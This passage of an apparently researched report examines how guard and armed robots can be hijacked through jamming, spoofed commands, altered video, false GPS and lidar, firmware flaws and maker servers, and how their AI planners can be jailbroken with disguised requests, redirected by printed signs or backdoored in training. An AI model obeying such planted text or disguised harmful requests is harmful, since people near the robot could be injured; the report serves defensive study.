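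Israel's more recent machines follow the same pattern, at least officially. The National Interest's *Israel’s Newest High-Tech Border Guard* describes a video about the Jaguar, an armed robotic vehicle for the border, in which an Israeli soldier says a person in the control room always handles a threat. In the West Bank, the army has installed turrets that fire tear gas, stun grenades and sponge-tipped bullets. The maker's chief executive says in the Los Angeles Times' *Israel deploys remote-controlled robotic guns in West Bank* (2022) that a person chooses the target. Software then tracks the target and fires only after allowing for wind and distance. A Palestinian activist in Hebron said residents feared someone might hack the weapon.

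Gaza's media office counted 23 cranes with machine guns and surveillance equipment, according to The National's *Israeli surveillance cranes mounted with machineguns add to psychological pressure in Gaza* (2026). Carroll's *Israel Installs Cranes Equipped With Unmanned Machine Guns to Kill Gazans* (2026) describes these guns as remotely operated, which would mean that a person fires them.

The Gaza fence is also the best-documented case of armed guard machines failing. On 7 October 2023, Hamas attacked the fence's towers with more than 100 drones while snipers shot at the cameras, according to experts cited by The Spokesman-Review. With the guns and cameras disabled, fighters crossed the border with relative ease. Such drones can cost as little as $6,500, while the fence cost $1 billion, according to Stars and Stripes. Drones also reportedly dropped explosives into the generators of communications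 towers, according to the Middle East Institute. Nobody appears to have hacked a gun, but disabling the guns was enough because, according to The Times of Israel's *Years of subterfuge, high-tech barrier paralyzed*, the army had relied too heavily on remote-controlled surveillance and weapons.

### Why a compromised guard is different

A hijacked guard robot is more useful to an intruder than a hijacked cargo robot, which provides only a vehicle and its load. The guard robot is already inside the fence, and it stores a map of the site and the patrol times. Other systems may act on its reports. For example, an alarm panel might cancel a fence alarm when the robot's video shows only a fox. The robot may also check badges and control who comes in. A corrupt human guard has the same advantages but has to be on site and can only be in one place at a time, whereas an intruder might direct a whole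 team of robots from another country.

Suppose a data centre has its own substation, a fenced yard where transformers lower the voltage of electricity from the grid. Four robot dogs patrol the site, and two armed robots on tracks, each with a rifle, wait in a garage near the gate. One server directs all six robots and unlocks the gate when a robot confirms a visitor's badge. An intruder then takes control of the server using one of the methods described in the next section. The armed robots are the most speculative part of this example, since nobody has reported any at a data centre.

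### The guards let an intruder pass

A van pulls up at two in the morning. The server accepts a false badge and opens the gate, while the nearest robot dog walks to the far side of the site. Staff at the security desk see video from the previous night. The people in the van cut into the transformers, and the log records their visit as maintenance.

Locking up the rifles would make no difference, because the intruders didn't need them. Switching off the robots would stop the false video, but it would also leave the site without patrols. The owner needs protection that the server cannot control. A human guard at the gate could look inside the van and telephone the person who supposedly booked the visit. A mechanical lock on the substation, with the key in the guard's pocket, would delay the intruders, and so would a better layout. *Nuclear Power Plant Security Assessment Technical Manual* (Whitehead,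 Potter and O'Connor) gives designers guidance on arranging a nuclear plant's buildings to protect against sabotage. A data centre could put its transformers behind an inner wall for the same reason.

Fence sensors with their own cables and alarm panel would still detect the van's passengers if they strayed from the approved route. But if staff have learned to ignore the fence alarm whenever the robots' video looks clear, the intruder does not need to disable the sensors.

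### The guards attack staff or rescuers

This time the intruder sets off the fire alarm and sends out the armed robots. Staff are gathering in the car park, and firefighters are on their way.

The best protection is to keep the rifles in a safe that two people have to open with mechanical keys, so that the robots leave the garage unarmed. This would delay the armed response to a real attack by a few minutes. An owner who bought armed robots for their speed might find that hard to accept.

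Once the rifles are mounted and loaded, fewer physical measures work. The Department of Energy's standard requires guns to accept physical stops, which keep the mount from turning too far, and software cannot override them. On a gun bolted to a roof, an installer could set the stops so that it can never point at the car park. Stops protect much less on a vehicle, because the whole vehicle can turn. A hand-operated switch that cuts power to the trigger would work on either, but only if someone has left it off or can reach it safely. Cutting the building's electricity would not stop a robot that runs on batteries.

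The intruder's server might block a stop command. Human guards would therefore need radios that work without that server, so that they could move staff behind concrete and tell the fire crew to stay back. They might also be able to disable the robots, at considerable risk to themselves.

This outcome is much less serious if the robots are unarmed. A robot dog could knock somebody over or block a stairway, which might matter in a fire, but it could not shoot into a crowd.

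### The guards keep repair crews out

A robot can also do harm by blocking a gate. Suppose the transformers have failed and the power company sends electricians. The server rejects their badges, and an armed robot aims at anyone who comes near. It doesn't have to fire, because no sensible repair crew will risk being shot. Meanwhile the site has power only until its diesel generators run out of fuel.

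The owner might instead want to switch the site off, perhaps because criminals or a malfunctioning AI system are using its computers to do damage. The power company can normally disconnect the line without entering the site, but the backup generators will then start and keep the computers running. The owner would therefore also need a switch outside the fence to shut down the generators and backup batteries. That switch would need a lock and an alarm, since a saboteur could use it too.

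Some electric locks open when they lose power, which would let in electricians but also any thieves. Others stay locked and keep everyone out, but a mechanical key kept off site would let electricians in. Cutting power to the charging stations would eventually stop the robots, though one that sits still at a gate could last a long time on a single charge.

Keeping the robots' rifles locked up would help a great deal. Robots that had been taken over could then block access to a site but not hold it under armed siege, and a crew with a truck could drag them out of the way. If the gate has a manual release, a human guard who knows the electricians could let them in.

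### How much risk unarmed robots pose

Patrol robots that only watch and leave decisions to people generally pose little risk of injury if hacked, but they can still compromise a site's security. The van in the first scenario got in without a weapon. The person who makes the final decision relies on what the robot shows, and false video can lead even a careful guard to the wrong one.

An intruder can also steal information without changing what the robot does. A robot that maps a site and inspects its equipment collects the positions of doors, cameras and transformers, and its video may show when the guards change shift. The owner might never notice the theft, and cleaning the robot's software would not undo it. Thieves could use the information months later without any further hacking, because a substation's layout is hard to change.

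Building plans and fixed cameras can leak the same kind of information, so the risk would remain without the robots. But a robot may gather much of it in one place and keep it up to date. An owner can limit the damage by deleting old video and maps that nobody needs, and by keeping robots out of the substation. RAND, a US research organisation, advises keeping robots out of the most critical sites altogether.

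## Taking over a robot through its links, sensors and software

An attacker can jam a robot's radio link, send it false commands, deceive its operator, spoof its sensors or change its software. Most of the public evidence comes from unarmed commercial robots, cars and laboratory equipment, so conclusions about armed robots are partly inferred.

*Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (Sabouri, 2026) surveys 130 publications relevant to remotely operated four-legged robots. By its own grading, only 15 offer peer-reviewed results from such robots. Most of the others concern cars, drones and industrial machines, or are manufacturers' documents and official notices of security flaws. The survey is therefore better evidence of what could go wrong than of how likely it is.

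### Jamming

To jam a command link, an attacker needs a transmitter that covers the right frequencies and is close or powerful enough. Encryption doesn't help, because the attacker isn't trying to get a message accepted. Sabouri cites results for one Wi-Fi setting in which the receiver lost practically every packet when the operator's signal was less than about two and a half times as powerful as the jamming (4 decibels), so a jammer can succeed with a weaker signal than the operator's. Some jammers transmit only when they detect the operator's signal, which saves power and makes them harder to find.

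A robot that loses its link enters its fallback state. A tracked robot can usually just stop. Stopping is riskier for a legged robot, and Sabouri warns that an emergency stop halfway up stairs could make it fall. However, the robot's own computer normally keeps it balanced, so losing the link alone shouldn't make it fall. A designer can also design the fallback for legs, for example by having the robot finish its step before crouching.

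One defence is frequency hopping, in which the console and the robot keep changing channels in an order that outsiders can't predict. In the version that Sabouri gives, both ends calculate

next channel = (current channel + F(key, time)) mod N

where N is the number of channels and F turns a secret key and the time into a number that looks random. An attacker without the key has to jam every channel. If there are 50 channels, a jammer that spreads its power evenly puts only 2% of it into each. A strong enough jammer can still win, and the two radios may fall out of step with each other.

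Another defence is a second link, such as a mobile network alongside Wi-Fi. Switching to it can take about two seconds, which is too long for a robot in mid-stride. Sending every command over both links at once avoids the delay. Sabouri found no tests of frequency hopping or backup links on walking robots.

### False commands

The Vision 60, a robot dog that patrols some data centres, was apparently easy to take over. *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2025), an advisory from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, describes a command link with no encryption or authentication. An attacker could record the operator's commands, imitate them and take full control from another computer. INCIBE rated the flaw critical, at 9.2 out of 10.

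A second advisory, INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (July 2026), describes three more flaws, in a newer version of the control app and its link to the robot. Someone on the robot's internal Wi-Fi network could watch its cameras, drive it and operate its emergency stop without logging in. An intruder could also join the operator's session unnoticed, or disconnect the operator and prevent them from regaining control. Neither advisory reports a fix or any known attack, or mentions whether the robots that armies use have the same flaws.

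Encryption scrambles a message so that an eavesdropper can't read it, while authentication lets the robot check who sent the message and whether anyone has changed it. In a common method of authentication, the console and the robot share a secret key. The console calculates a short code from the key and the command, then sends the code with the command. The robot repeats the calculation and rejects the command if it gets a different result.

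An intruder without the key can't produce the right code for "drive forward", but could record a genuine "drive forward" message and send it again an hour later. Each message therefore also needs a serial number or a timestamp, so that the robot accepts it only once.

Boston Dynamics' Spot encrypts its connections, gives each robot its own keys and uses digital certificates to check who is connecting. Sabouri rates Spot's security at 8.8 out of 10, and both the Vision 60 and the Chinese company Unitree's robots at 2.2. These scores are one researcher's judgement, and Spot's is based largely on what Boston Dynamics has published.

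Encryption typically adds only 1 to 3 milliseconds of delay to each packet, which is too little to justify leaving it out. Administering it is a larger burden. ROS 2, a software framework that many robots use, supports encryption and authentication, but teams often leave them off because somebody has to issue and manage a certificate for every component.

Authentication also fails if an intruder has a genuine key or sits down at a logged-in console. Revoking a key may not end the access it gave. Sabouri cites a 2022 study that found that components of a ROS 2 system could keep their access after the owner revoked their certificates. At a guarded site, a contractor who left last month might still be able to send commands.

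Designers can also limit what a command can do, whoever sends it. Suppose a robot should stay at least 2 metres from people. A safety filter based on a control barrier function could cap the speed v at which it approaches someone at distance d:

v ≤ a(d − 2)

If a is 0.5 per second, the robot may approach at 2 metres per second from 6 metres away, at 0.5 metres per second from 3 metres, and not at all from 2 metres. If anyone orders a higher speed, the filter substitutes the nearest allowed speed. This would stop an intruder from ramming people with the robot, at least while the sensors can detect them. It would not restrict a gun unless the designer wrote a similar rule for aiming and firing. An intruder who controls the onboard computer could also switch the filter off.

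### Altered video

An attacker can alter a robot's video only from a point on the network between the robot and the operator's console, or from a computer at either end. The attacker can then replay old footage, remove something from the picture or delay the video. The robot still follows the operator's orders, but the operator gives the wrong order because the video is misleading. Even if a person has to approve each shot, an attacker who hides a bystander from view can lead that person to approve a shot that hits the bystander.

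Adding delay is the simplest of these attacks, and the operator may mistake it for a poor connection. Sabouri cites research in which delays above 200 milliseconds substantially hindered operators and delays above 500 milliseconds made precise work impossible. Delays and flicker can also cause nausea in an operator wearing a virtual-reality headset, and the symptoms may last for hours.

If the camera authenticates and time-stamps each frame, the console can reject old or edited ones, unless the intruder already controls the computer that does the stamping. Software can also look for statistical signs of replayed data, but Sabouri reports that standard tests catch only 35% to 75% of replays when set to give false alarms 5% of the time. At that rate, one check a minute would produce about 72 false alarms a day, and guards would soon ignore them.

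A cheaper way to check for faked video is for the operator to turn the robot's camera without warning and see whether the picture turns with it. A recording would fail this test, though an attacker who edits live video might pass. A fixed camera with its own cable gives the operator a second view that the attacker would have to fake separately.

### False positions and distances

GPS signals are faint by the time they reach the ground, so a small transmitter nearby can drown them out or imitate them. If an attacker's false signals place a patrol robot 20 metres east of its true position, it will drive 20 metres west to get back on its route, and its map will then show it on the route. Sabouri cites a study of road vehicles in which 82% of attempts to push a vehicle off the road this way succeeded.

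Protecting the command link doesn't stop an attacker from faking the satellite signals a robot uses to find its position, because the attack involves no false command. The robot has to compare the satellite position with other evidence, such as how far its legs or wheels have moved and what its cameras show. A robot that works indoors may not use satellite positioning at all.

Iran may have captured a US military drone with false GPS signals. In December 2011 it displayed an RQ-170 Sentinel, a stealth surveillance aircraft, that looked largely intact. An Iranian engineer told the Christian Science Monitor that specialists had jammed the drone's command link, which put it on autopilot, and then sent its GPS receiver false signals so that it landed in Iran as if it were at its home base. US officials blamed a malfunction. Each government had reasons to prefer its own version, and no independent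 investigator has published findings on the aircraft.

Military GPS receivers can use encrypted signals that are hard to imitate, so the engineer's account also has to explain why the drone would accept false ones. Perhaps the jamming also blocked the encrypted signals and the drone fell back on civilian ones, but nobody has shown publicly that an RQ-170 would do that. In June 2012 a team led by Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas at Austin misled a small civilian helicopter drone with false GPS signals. The test makes the general method credible but doesn't establish what happened in Iran.

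Attackers can also falsify the distances a robot measures. Many robots use lidar, a scanner that measures distance by timing reflected laser light. In early tests on the sensing systems of self-driving cars, researchers using commercially available laser equipment falsified distances in 75% of attempts. Other researchers erased most of the laser points that marked an obstacle, and a well-placed mirror can hide an object without transmitting any signal. Sabouri expects lower success rates against a walking robot because its scanner moves constantly, whereas most of the tests used stationary targets in a laboratory.

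A defence called CARLO reduced the success rate of fake-obstacle attacks from 80% to 2.3% by checking whether the scene is physically possible. A real van hides the wall behind it, so if the scanner still detects the wall, the van is probably fake. Researchers tested CARLO on data from cars, which drive on flat roads, and it might work less well among pipes and handrails.

### Flaws in the robot's own software

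An attacker who finds a flaw in a robot's onboard software needs only a way to reach it, such as Bluetooth, Wi-Fi or a maintenance cable. They may then be able to change the robot's movements, video and event log at the same time.

Unitree's robots are the best-studied example. Security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre found a flaw in the Bluetooth feature that connects a new robot to Wi-Fi. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre, 2025) explains that anyone within Bluetooth range could use the flaw to run their own software with full control of the machine. The robot did not properly check the data it received, and every unit used the same encryption keys. The flaw affected both humanoids and robot dogs.

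Makris claimed that "the robots can easily infect each other", according to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025). An infected robot could look for others within Bluetooth range and take them over without human help. But the pair's published demonstration only restarts a robot, so at that point they had inferred the spread from how the flaw works.

Sabouri reports that in a demonstration later in 2025 at GEEKCon, a security conference in Shanghai, compromised Unitree robots passed the attack to nearby units over Bluetooth. *Hacking Embodied AI*, by Recorded Future, a company that sells information about security threats, adds that voice commands could also hijack the robots and that the attack could reach units nobody was using. Both accounts are brief and second-hand, and neither gives the number of robots or their software versions. They support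 the claim that one robot can infect another nearby, but not that an attack has ever spread through a working fleet.

Makris and Finisterre first contacted Unitree in May 2025 and published in September, two months after the company stopped replying. Unitree then announced that it had completed most of the fixes and would send them out soon. Makris was also worried about Nottinghamshire Police in England, who had begun testing a Unitree Go2 robot dog. He told IEEE Spectrum that the researchers had tried to warn the force before going public but got no answer.

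In August 2026, after those fixes, a researcher disclosed two more ways to take over a version of the G1, Unitree's smaller humanoid. One attack starts over Bluetooth and gives the attacker full control of the computer that moves the robot, according to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026). The Hacker News could not confirm that any released software fixes either flaw.

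*The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025) is the most detailed public study of the G1. Mayoral-Vilches took one apart, copied its files, reverse-engineered its software and recorded its network traffic. The G1 protects its configuration files with two layers of encryption. He recovered the key to the outer layer, which is the same on every G1, in less than 0.02 seconds. He could not break the inner layer, which depends on the individual robot's hardware, in more than 500 attempts.

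He gave the G1's security a B+ and called it probably the most elaborate in any commercial robot. That grade is hard to reconcile with a Bluetooth flaw that would give a passer-by full control. A table in the study also lists the G1 as having no secrets written into its software, although the shared key is one.

The study also claims that the G1 sends sound, images and maps to servers in China without telling its owner. In a ten-minute recording, Mayoral-Vilches found that the robot did contact the servers, sending reports every five minutes on its battery, joints, temperatures and running software. But in the joint paper, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues acknowledge that their limited inspection could not confirm that it sends sound, images or maps.

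Judging by the study's own figures, the G1 probably wasn't streaming continuous video over these connections. It sent 187,378 bytes to the main server in ten minutes, an average of about 2,500 bits per second, which is far too little for video. The study instead quotes a rate of 1.03 megabits per second, but at that rate the robot would have sent about 77 million bytes. An intruder could still use the G1 to spy, because it has microphones, a camera and software for streaming to the cloud.

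Mayoral-Vilches founded Alias Robotics, which develops a security AI of the kind the study recommends as a defence. He ran this AI on the G1, where it looked for weaknesses in Unitree's servers and prepared attacks that he did not let it carry out. His business gives him a reason to stress the danger, and this shows in the surveillance claim. But Makris and Finisterre found the Bluetooth flaw independently, so that finding doesn't depend on his word.

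Makers can prevent many of these attacks by giving each robot its own cryptographic keys and designing it to check all incoming data and install only software with a valid digital signature. Owners have fewer options. Mayoral-Vilches advises them to switch off Bluetooth and connect Unitree robots only to an isolated Wi-Fi network. He told IEEE Spectrum that "you need to hack the robot to secure it for real", which few police forces are equipped to do.

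### Access through the maker's servers

Robots accept commands from their maker's servers, so an attacker who breaks into a server, or finds a flaw in it, can reach robots anywhere in the world.

According to Recorded Future, researchers discovered in 2025 that the Go1, an earlier Unitree robot dog, had an undocumented remote-access service. Outsiders could use it to locate these robots around the world and watch live video from any that were online. They could also take full control of a robot if its owner had never changed the default password. Recorded Future leaves open whether the service was a deliberate backdoor or bad design, but the danger to the owner is the same either way.

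Unitree's servers also made one of the 2026 attacks on the G1 easier. Security Affairs' *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* reports that the servers would unlock a robot's secret key for anyone with a free account, without checking that they owned the robot. Unitree added that check in July 2026, according to the researcher who reported the flaw. Because the flaw was on the server, Unitree could fix it for every robot at once, but owners could not have fixed it themselves.

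A site owner can use a firewall to block connections between the robots and their maker. Staff then have to obtain each update, test it on one robot and install it by hand, and the robots will run with known flaws until they finish. Testing is still worthwhile when an update carries the maker's digital signature, because the signature shows that the update is genuine, not that it is harmless.

### How much time a supervisor has

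Sabouri estimates how long each kind of attack on a four-legged robot would take to cause harm.

| Attack | Result | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|
| Injected commands | Fall, possible injury to people | Under 0.1 seconds |
| Jamming on stairs | Uncontrolled fall | Under 0.2 seconds |
| False lidar data | Fall or collision | Under 0.5 seconds |
| Intercepted and delayed video | Collision | 1 to 3 seconds |
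| Small changes to joint-speed data | Fall after several steps | 2 to 5 seconds |
| False satellite positions | Robot enters a dangerous area or its mission fails | 10 to 60 seconds |
| Making the operator nauseous | Operator has to stop | 2 to 5 minutes |
| Backdoor from a supplier | Data theft or a coordinated attack | Days to months |

Some of these figures come from experiments, some from Sabouri's engineering judgement and some from speculation, so they are useful mainly for distinguishing seconds from minutes. The shortest apply only when the robot is doing something precarious, since an injected command to turn left in an empty car park would probably hurt nobody.

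A person needs about a quarter of a second to react to something expected. If the video arrives 0.1 seconds late and the stop command takes 0.05 seconds to travel back, the robot receives the command 0.4 seconds after the trouble starts. By then, a robot that received a false command, or that somebody jammed while it was on the stairs, has fallen. A supervisor who first has to work out what is happening will take several seconds. The robot therefore has to protect itself against these attacks automatically, by rejecting the command or choosing a safe fallback.

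A supervisor has enough time to step in when a robot receives false satellite positions, since a robot walking at 1.5 metres per second covers 15 to 90 metres in 10 to 60 seconds. But the supervisor's map shows the false position, so nothing on it looks wrong. The supervisor would have to notice that the video doesn't match the map, or see the robot on a fixed camera. A supervisor who watches six robots in turn, for ten seconds each, sees each robot only once a minute.

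The estimates don't cover gunfire. If a gun is loaded and already pointing at somebody, an intruder who can fire it could do so before any supervisor could react. A supervisor would have to intervene earlier, while the robot is driving somewhere unexpected or its gun is still turning.

### Do encryption and closed networks protect military robots?

A Bluetooth flaw in a commercial humanoid is weak evidence that a military vehicle's command link is vulnerable. Military radios usually encrypt and authenticate commands, which would defeat the simplest attacks on the Vision 60, and outsiders can't easily reach a closed network. The public evidence is also skewed toward Unitree's robots, which researchers choose partly because they are affordable and easy to buy.

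Armies don't always encrypt their links. In December 2009 the Wall Street Journal reported that insurgents in Iraq had used cheap commercial software to intercept unencrypted video from US Predator drones. The insurgents could watch the video but apparently could not control the aircraft.

Official audits are better evidence than single incidents. *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity*, published in October 2018 by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed the Defense Department's own security tests from 2012 to 2017. Testers had found serious weaknesses in nearly all the weapon systems under development that they examined. They often used simple tools and went unnoticed. One two-person team got into a system within an hour and had full control within a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds.

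Programme officials told GAO that their systems were secure, and some dismissed test results as unrealistic. That objection is partly fair, since testers sometimes start with access that an enemy would first have to obtain. But the tests also had short deadlines and limited scope, whereas a hostile government can spend years on one weapon. The officials' confidence is also harder to credit because one programme had corrected only one of 20 weaknesses identified in an earlier assessment.

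A follow-up GAO report in March 2021 found that the department was doing more security testing and had better access to experts. But three of the five programmes whose contracts GAO examined had awarded them without cybersecurity requirements. Contractors generally build what they are contracted to build, and adding protection later costs more.

These audits show that a weapon isn't necessarily secure just because it is military. They found problems such as weak passwords, and encryption can't keep out an intruder who logs in as the administrator. The audits covered large US weapon programmes and didn't name the systems, so they can't show how secure any particular armed robot is, and they don't show that an enemy has ever taken over a US weapon.

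Even perfect encryption wouldn't stop jamming or false lidar data. A closed network also still needs updates, which may arrive on a laptop that somebody has tampered with.

Military and commercial robots also overlap. Sabouri says US and allied forces widely use the Vision 60 for perimeter security and reconnaissance. A police force or data centre that buys the commercial version has even less reason to expect military-grade protection. Recorded Future recommends that buyers ask the maker what data a robot sends home and how it receives updates, and that they plan how to keep working if they have to take the whole fleet out of service.

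## Manipulating the AI model that directs a robot

Some robots take instructions in ordinary language and use an AI model to work out what to do. An attacker may be able to redirect such a robot with a spoken request or a printed sign, without breaking into anything. Someone who can influence the model's training may also be able to plant harmful behaviour in it long before the robot reaches a site.

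### From an instruction to a movement

These robots use foundation models, which are large neural networks trained on huge collections of text and images. A language model handles text, and a vision-language model also handles images. *SoK* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a review of 96 papers on the security and privacy of such robots, describes how the parts fit together.

Suppose a guard tells a robot dog to check whether the substation gate is shut. Perception software turns the camera image into observations, such as a fence ahead and a gate on the left. The AI model, G, then makes a plan:

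plan = G(instruction, observations so far)

The plan might be to walk to the gate, look at the latch and report back. Another component, the policy, uses the plan and the observations to choose the next action, and a controller converts that action into joint movements. The robot takes a step, the camera supplies a new image, and the cycle repeats. A vision-language-action model (VLA) serves as both planner and policy, often without writing out a plan that somebody could check.

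The robot is vulnerable because its instructions and observations go into the same model. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, explain that a vision-language model converts words and pictures into a shared internal form before combining them. A sign in the picture can therefore affect the plan much as the guard's instruction does. The model may have learned to obey the guard and ignore the sign, but nothing in its structure forces it to. *AuthGuard-R* (2026) lists other routes for planted instructions, including speech, web pages, the robot's memory and messages from other AI agents. Encrypting the command link doesn't stop these attacks, just as it doesn't stop false satellite signals.

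### Harmful requests in disguise

Barez (2026), an AI researcher at the University of Oxford's Oxford Martin School, reports in *AI robots can go rogue* that he and US colleagues used text alone to get a range of AI-controlled robots to do hazardous things. The robots refused direct requests to hurt people but complied when the researchers presented a request as film dialogue. The article, which the school ran in June 2026, gives no trial numbers.

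The paper behind it appears to be *Beyond alignment* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2026), published in Science Robotics in April, on which Barez is a co-author. Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026) attributes the paper's best-known example, involving an explosive device, to earlier research that the paper cites. The figures come from that earlier work, *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2024). If Barez and his colleagues also ran newer trials, neither account gives the results.

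The 2024 team tested a driving model from Nvidia, a wheeled Jackal robot that used GPT-4o as its planner, and a Unitree Go2 robot dog with a built-in voice assistant based on GPT-3.5. For each system they chose seven harmful actions, such as hitting a person or blocking an emergency exit, and tried five times with each method to get the system to perform each action.

| System | Direct request | Vaguer request after a refusal | Automated attack |
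|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia driving model | 5 of 35 | 35 of 35 | 35 of 35 |
| Jackal | 1 of 35 | 32 of 35 | 35 of 35 |
| Go2 | 3 of 35 | 34 of 35 | 35 of 35 |

In the automated attack, one language model writes a request and the robot's model answers it. A second model scores how harmful the answer is, and a third checks whether the robot could carry it out. The scores go back to the first model, which tries again, up to ten times. The results in the middle column are more worrying because that attack needed no special software. The researchers asked again with fewer details, and the robots nearly always complied.

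The perfect scores are weaker evidence about today's robots than they appear, because the language models are old and each system was tested on only seven actions. The driving model only wrote plans, so no car moved. Barez describes a robot dog that picked out crowds as places for a bomb, but in the 2024 paper the Jackal searched for those places. The dog made a mock delivery by walking forward a metre and sitting down. That would be harmless unless the dog was carrying a bomb, and the model's only evidence of a bomb was the speaker's claim.

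The attacker also had to be able to give the robot instructions. A stranger could do this if the robot takes voice commands from anyone. If it accepts commands only from an authenticated console, the method would mainly help an insider whose job includes giving the robot routine orders.

### Do newer models refuse?

Tests on current models suggest that an attacker may not need to disguise a harmful request. Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026), in *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, gave seven recent models five plainly worded tasks, such as stabbing a doll or putting a can of compressed air on a burner. The models refused 73% of the requests when a user asked for written instructions, but only 18% to 25% when they controlled a simulated robot arm. On a real two-armed robot, they refused in 18% of the 612 trials where they set the gripper's position and 41% of the 252 where they set the joint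 angles.

Models often failed to recognise the object, but this can't fully explain why they didn't refuse, because telling the simulated robot's model what the objects were did not raise the refusal rate. Given the same list of objects, GPT-5.6 Sol refused every time to stab the doll when tested in text, but attempted it every time when it controlled the arm. The study used only one wording for each task and few trials for each combination of task and model.

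*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) tested six models on harmless-sounding instructions in dangerous scenes, such as an order to put away a knife when the only free space is a child's toy box. The 11,480 trials also included safe versions of the same tasks. In the dangerous scenes, the rate of unsafe actions rose from 14% in chat to 47% when the models controlled a simulated arm. In 73% of the unsafe cases, the model had pointed out the hazard before going ahead. When an operator insisted, models controlling the arm were also about twice as likely to give way as models in chat, even though the operator offered only reassurance, a claim of authority and a complaint about the delay, all of which an intruder at a console could also offer.

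All of the increase came from three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash went from 2% to 80%. The three closed models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, showed no measurable rise, whereas Sun and colleagues found that closed models refused far less once they controlled a robot. The robots' controls may explain some of the difference between the two studies. Alt gave the models ready-made commands such as "pick" and "pour", and ensured that the information they received always revealed the hazard. A buyer should therefore test a model on the robot that will use it rather than rely on how it behaves in chat.

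### Signs in front of the camera

Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, showed three models photographs of a table with fruit, coloured baskets and a printed note. The models were ordered to put fruit in the blue basket, and the note was meant to change that. Over 5,670 trials, some with a harmless note for comparison, the notes succeeded 27% of the time against GPT-4o, 29% against Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5% against Qwen3-VL-32B. Notes written as if from someone in authority worked on all three. Stating the full sorting rule in the order did not protect the models. Gemini obeyed the note in 41% of those trials, compared with 21% when the order named only the basket.

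No robot moved in these tests, and newer models may do better. In 99.9% of the successful attacks, the model's explanation mentioned the note, so a person or program that checked the explanation before a robot acted might catch the attack.

A more determined attacker can test signs on a model in advance. Burbano and colleagues did this to find the wording, colour, size and position that worked best. One plain sign failed to make a driving model proceed toward pedestrians, but the same word in different colours succeeded. Their best success rates were 95.5% against a system that tracks objects from a drone and 72.8% against one that chooses emergency landing sites. On a real robotic vehicle, the success rate was at least 87%. They give the hypothetical example of a police drone looking for a getaway car until someone on the ground holds up a sign with other instructions.

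A sign can also exploit a robot's caution. *AuthGuard-R* cites research in which false but plausible warnings kept a robot stopped or distracted. A false notice about a gas leak might alone keep a patrol robot away from a substation, and training the robot to be more careful could make this worse.

Several defences are easy to add. Samarakoon and colleagues found that warning the model to ignore text in the scene stopped 75% to 100% of attacks, depending on the model, and that a two-stage check stopped 85% to 100%. Blanking out all text stopped every attack, but this is unsuitable for a guard robot that has to read badges or number plates.

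Barez argues for protection that still works when the model is wrong, such as zones around people that a robot's arms cannot enter. The model must not be able to switch these limits off. In the 2024 experiments, the researchers got the Go2 to disable its own obstacle avoidance. Limits on movement also wouldn't stop a guard robot from walking away from an intruder, since it wouldn't have touched anyone or entered a forbidden area. To detect that, the owner needs a separate check that the robot is doing its authorised job.

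### Hidden behaviour from training

A trained model can contain a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the model encounters a trigger, such as a phrase or an object. The behaviour is spread across the millions or billions of numbers that the model learned in training, so the code may contain nothing suspicious.

Researchers have built such backdoors into robot models. *BadVLA* (2025) describes a model that, in simulation, completed more than 95% of its tasks normally but failed more than 95% of the time when a small block of pixels appeared in the image. A mug or a stick in view could also trigger the failure. In *TrapVLA*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) used text triggers and could choose how the robot failed, for example by making it grasp slightly to one side of an object. They tested this on real robots as well as in simulation. A miss of a few centimetres looks like an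 ordinary error rather than an attack. The researchers controlled the training in these experiments, so the results show that a backdoor works once it is in the model, but not how easily an outsider could get one into a product.

Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, examine who could tamper with an AI model. An outsider can put poisoned text on public websites and hope that a developer collects it. Banerjee and Aarne cite research by Anthropic, an AI company, in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with up to 13 billion parameters. An insider can do more, because the later stages of training mostly use private data. Someone could also swap the finished model for an altered copy. Banerjee and Aarne consider governments the most likely culprits, and also discuss disloyal employees, terrorist groups and AI systems that tamper with their successors.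 For a guard robot, insiders would include staff at the robot's maker and any contractor who adapts the model to the site.

They also warn of secret loyalties, where a model always works for somebody's interests without needing a trigger. They judged that current models were not yet capable enough to scheme in this way. Backdoors, however, are already feasible. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator planted text in public code repositories. That text later became training data for DeepSeek R1, a Chinese language model, and users could then bypass the model's safeguards.

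Ordinary testing can easily miss a rare trigger. Suppose the trigger turns up by chance in one scene in a million, and the buyer tests the robot in 10,000 different scenes. The chance that at least one test contains it is

1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^10,000 ≈ 1%

An attacker can choose an even rarer trigger, such as a particular pattern on a jacket. Tests of how well the robot does its job won't help either, because the robot still does its job well. Banerjee and Aarne also cite research in which a reviewer missed poisoned training data despite having been told about the attack.

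The proposed defences therefore start before the model is finished. Developers can limit who has access to the training systems and keep logs that nobody can edit undetected. They can filter training data and record where each part came from, so that they can find the affected models if a source turns out to be poisoned. A digital signature on each saved version of the model would reveal if someone had swapped it for another, but not if its training data had been poisoned. Independent reviewers can test the model's behaviour and search its internal numbers for signs of tampering. None of these measures is certain to work, so Banerjee and Aarne also want monitoring after deployment to block harmful actions, whatever their cause. They consider all these defences underdeveloped and recommend that the US government organise exercises in which security firms try to poison leading models.

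Banerjee and Aarne describe a hypothetical backdoored drone that works normally until it sees a certain marker, then refuses to attack. Nobody has publicly reported finding such a backdoor in a fielded weapon. That is only mildly reassuring, since a backdoor like this would be hard to find and an army that found one might keep it secret.

### Weapons with narrower software

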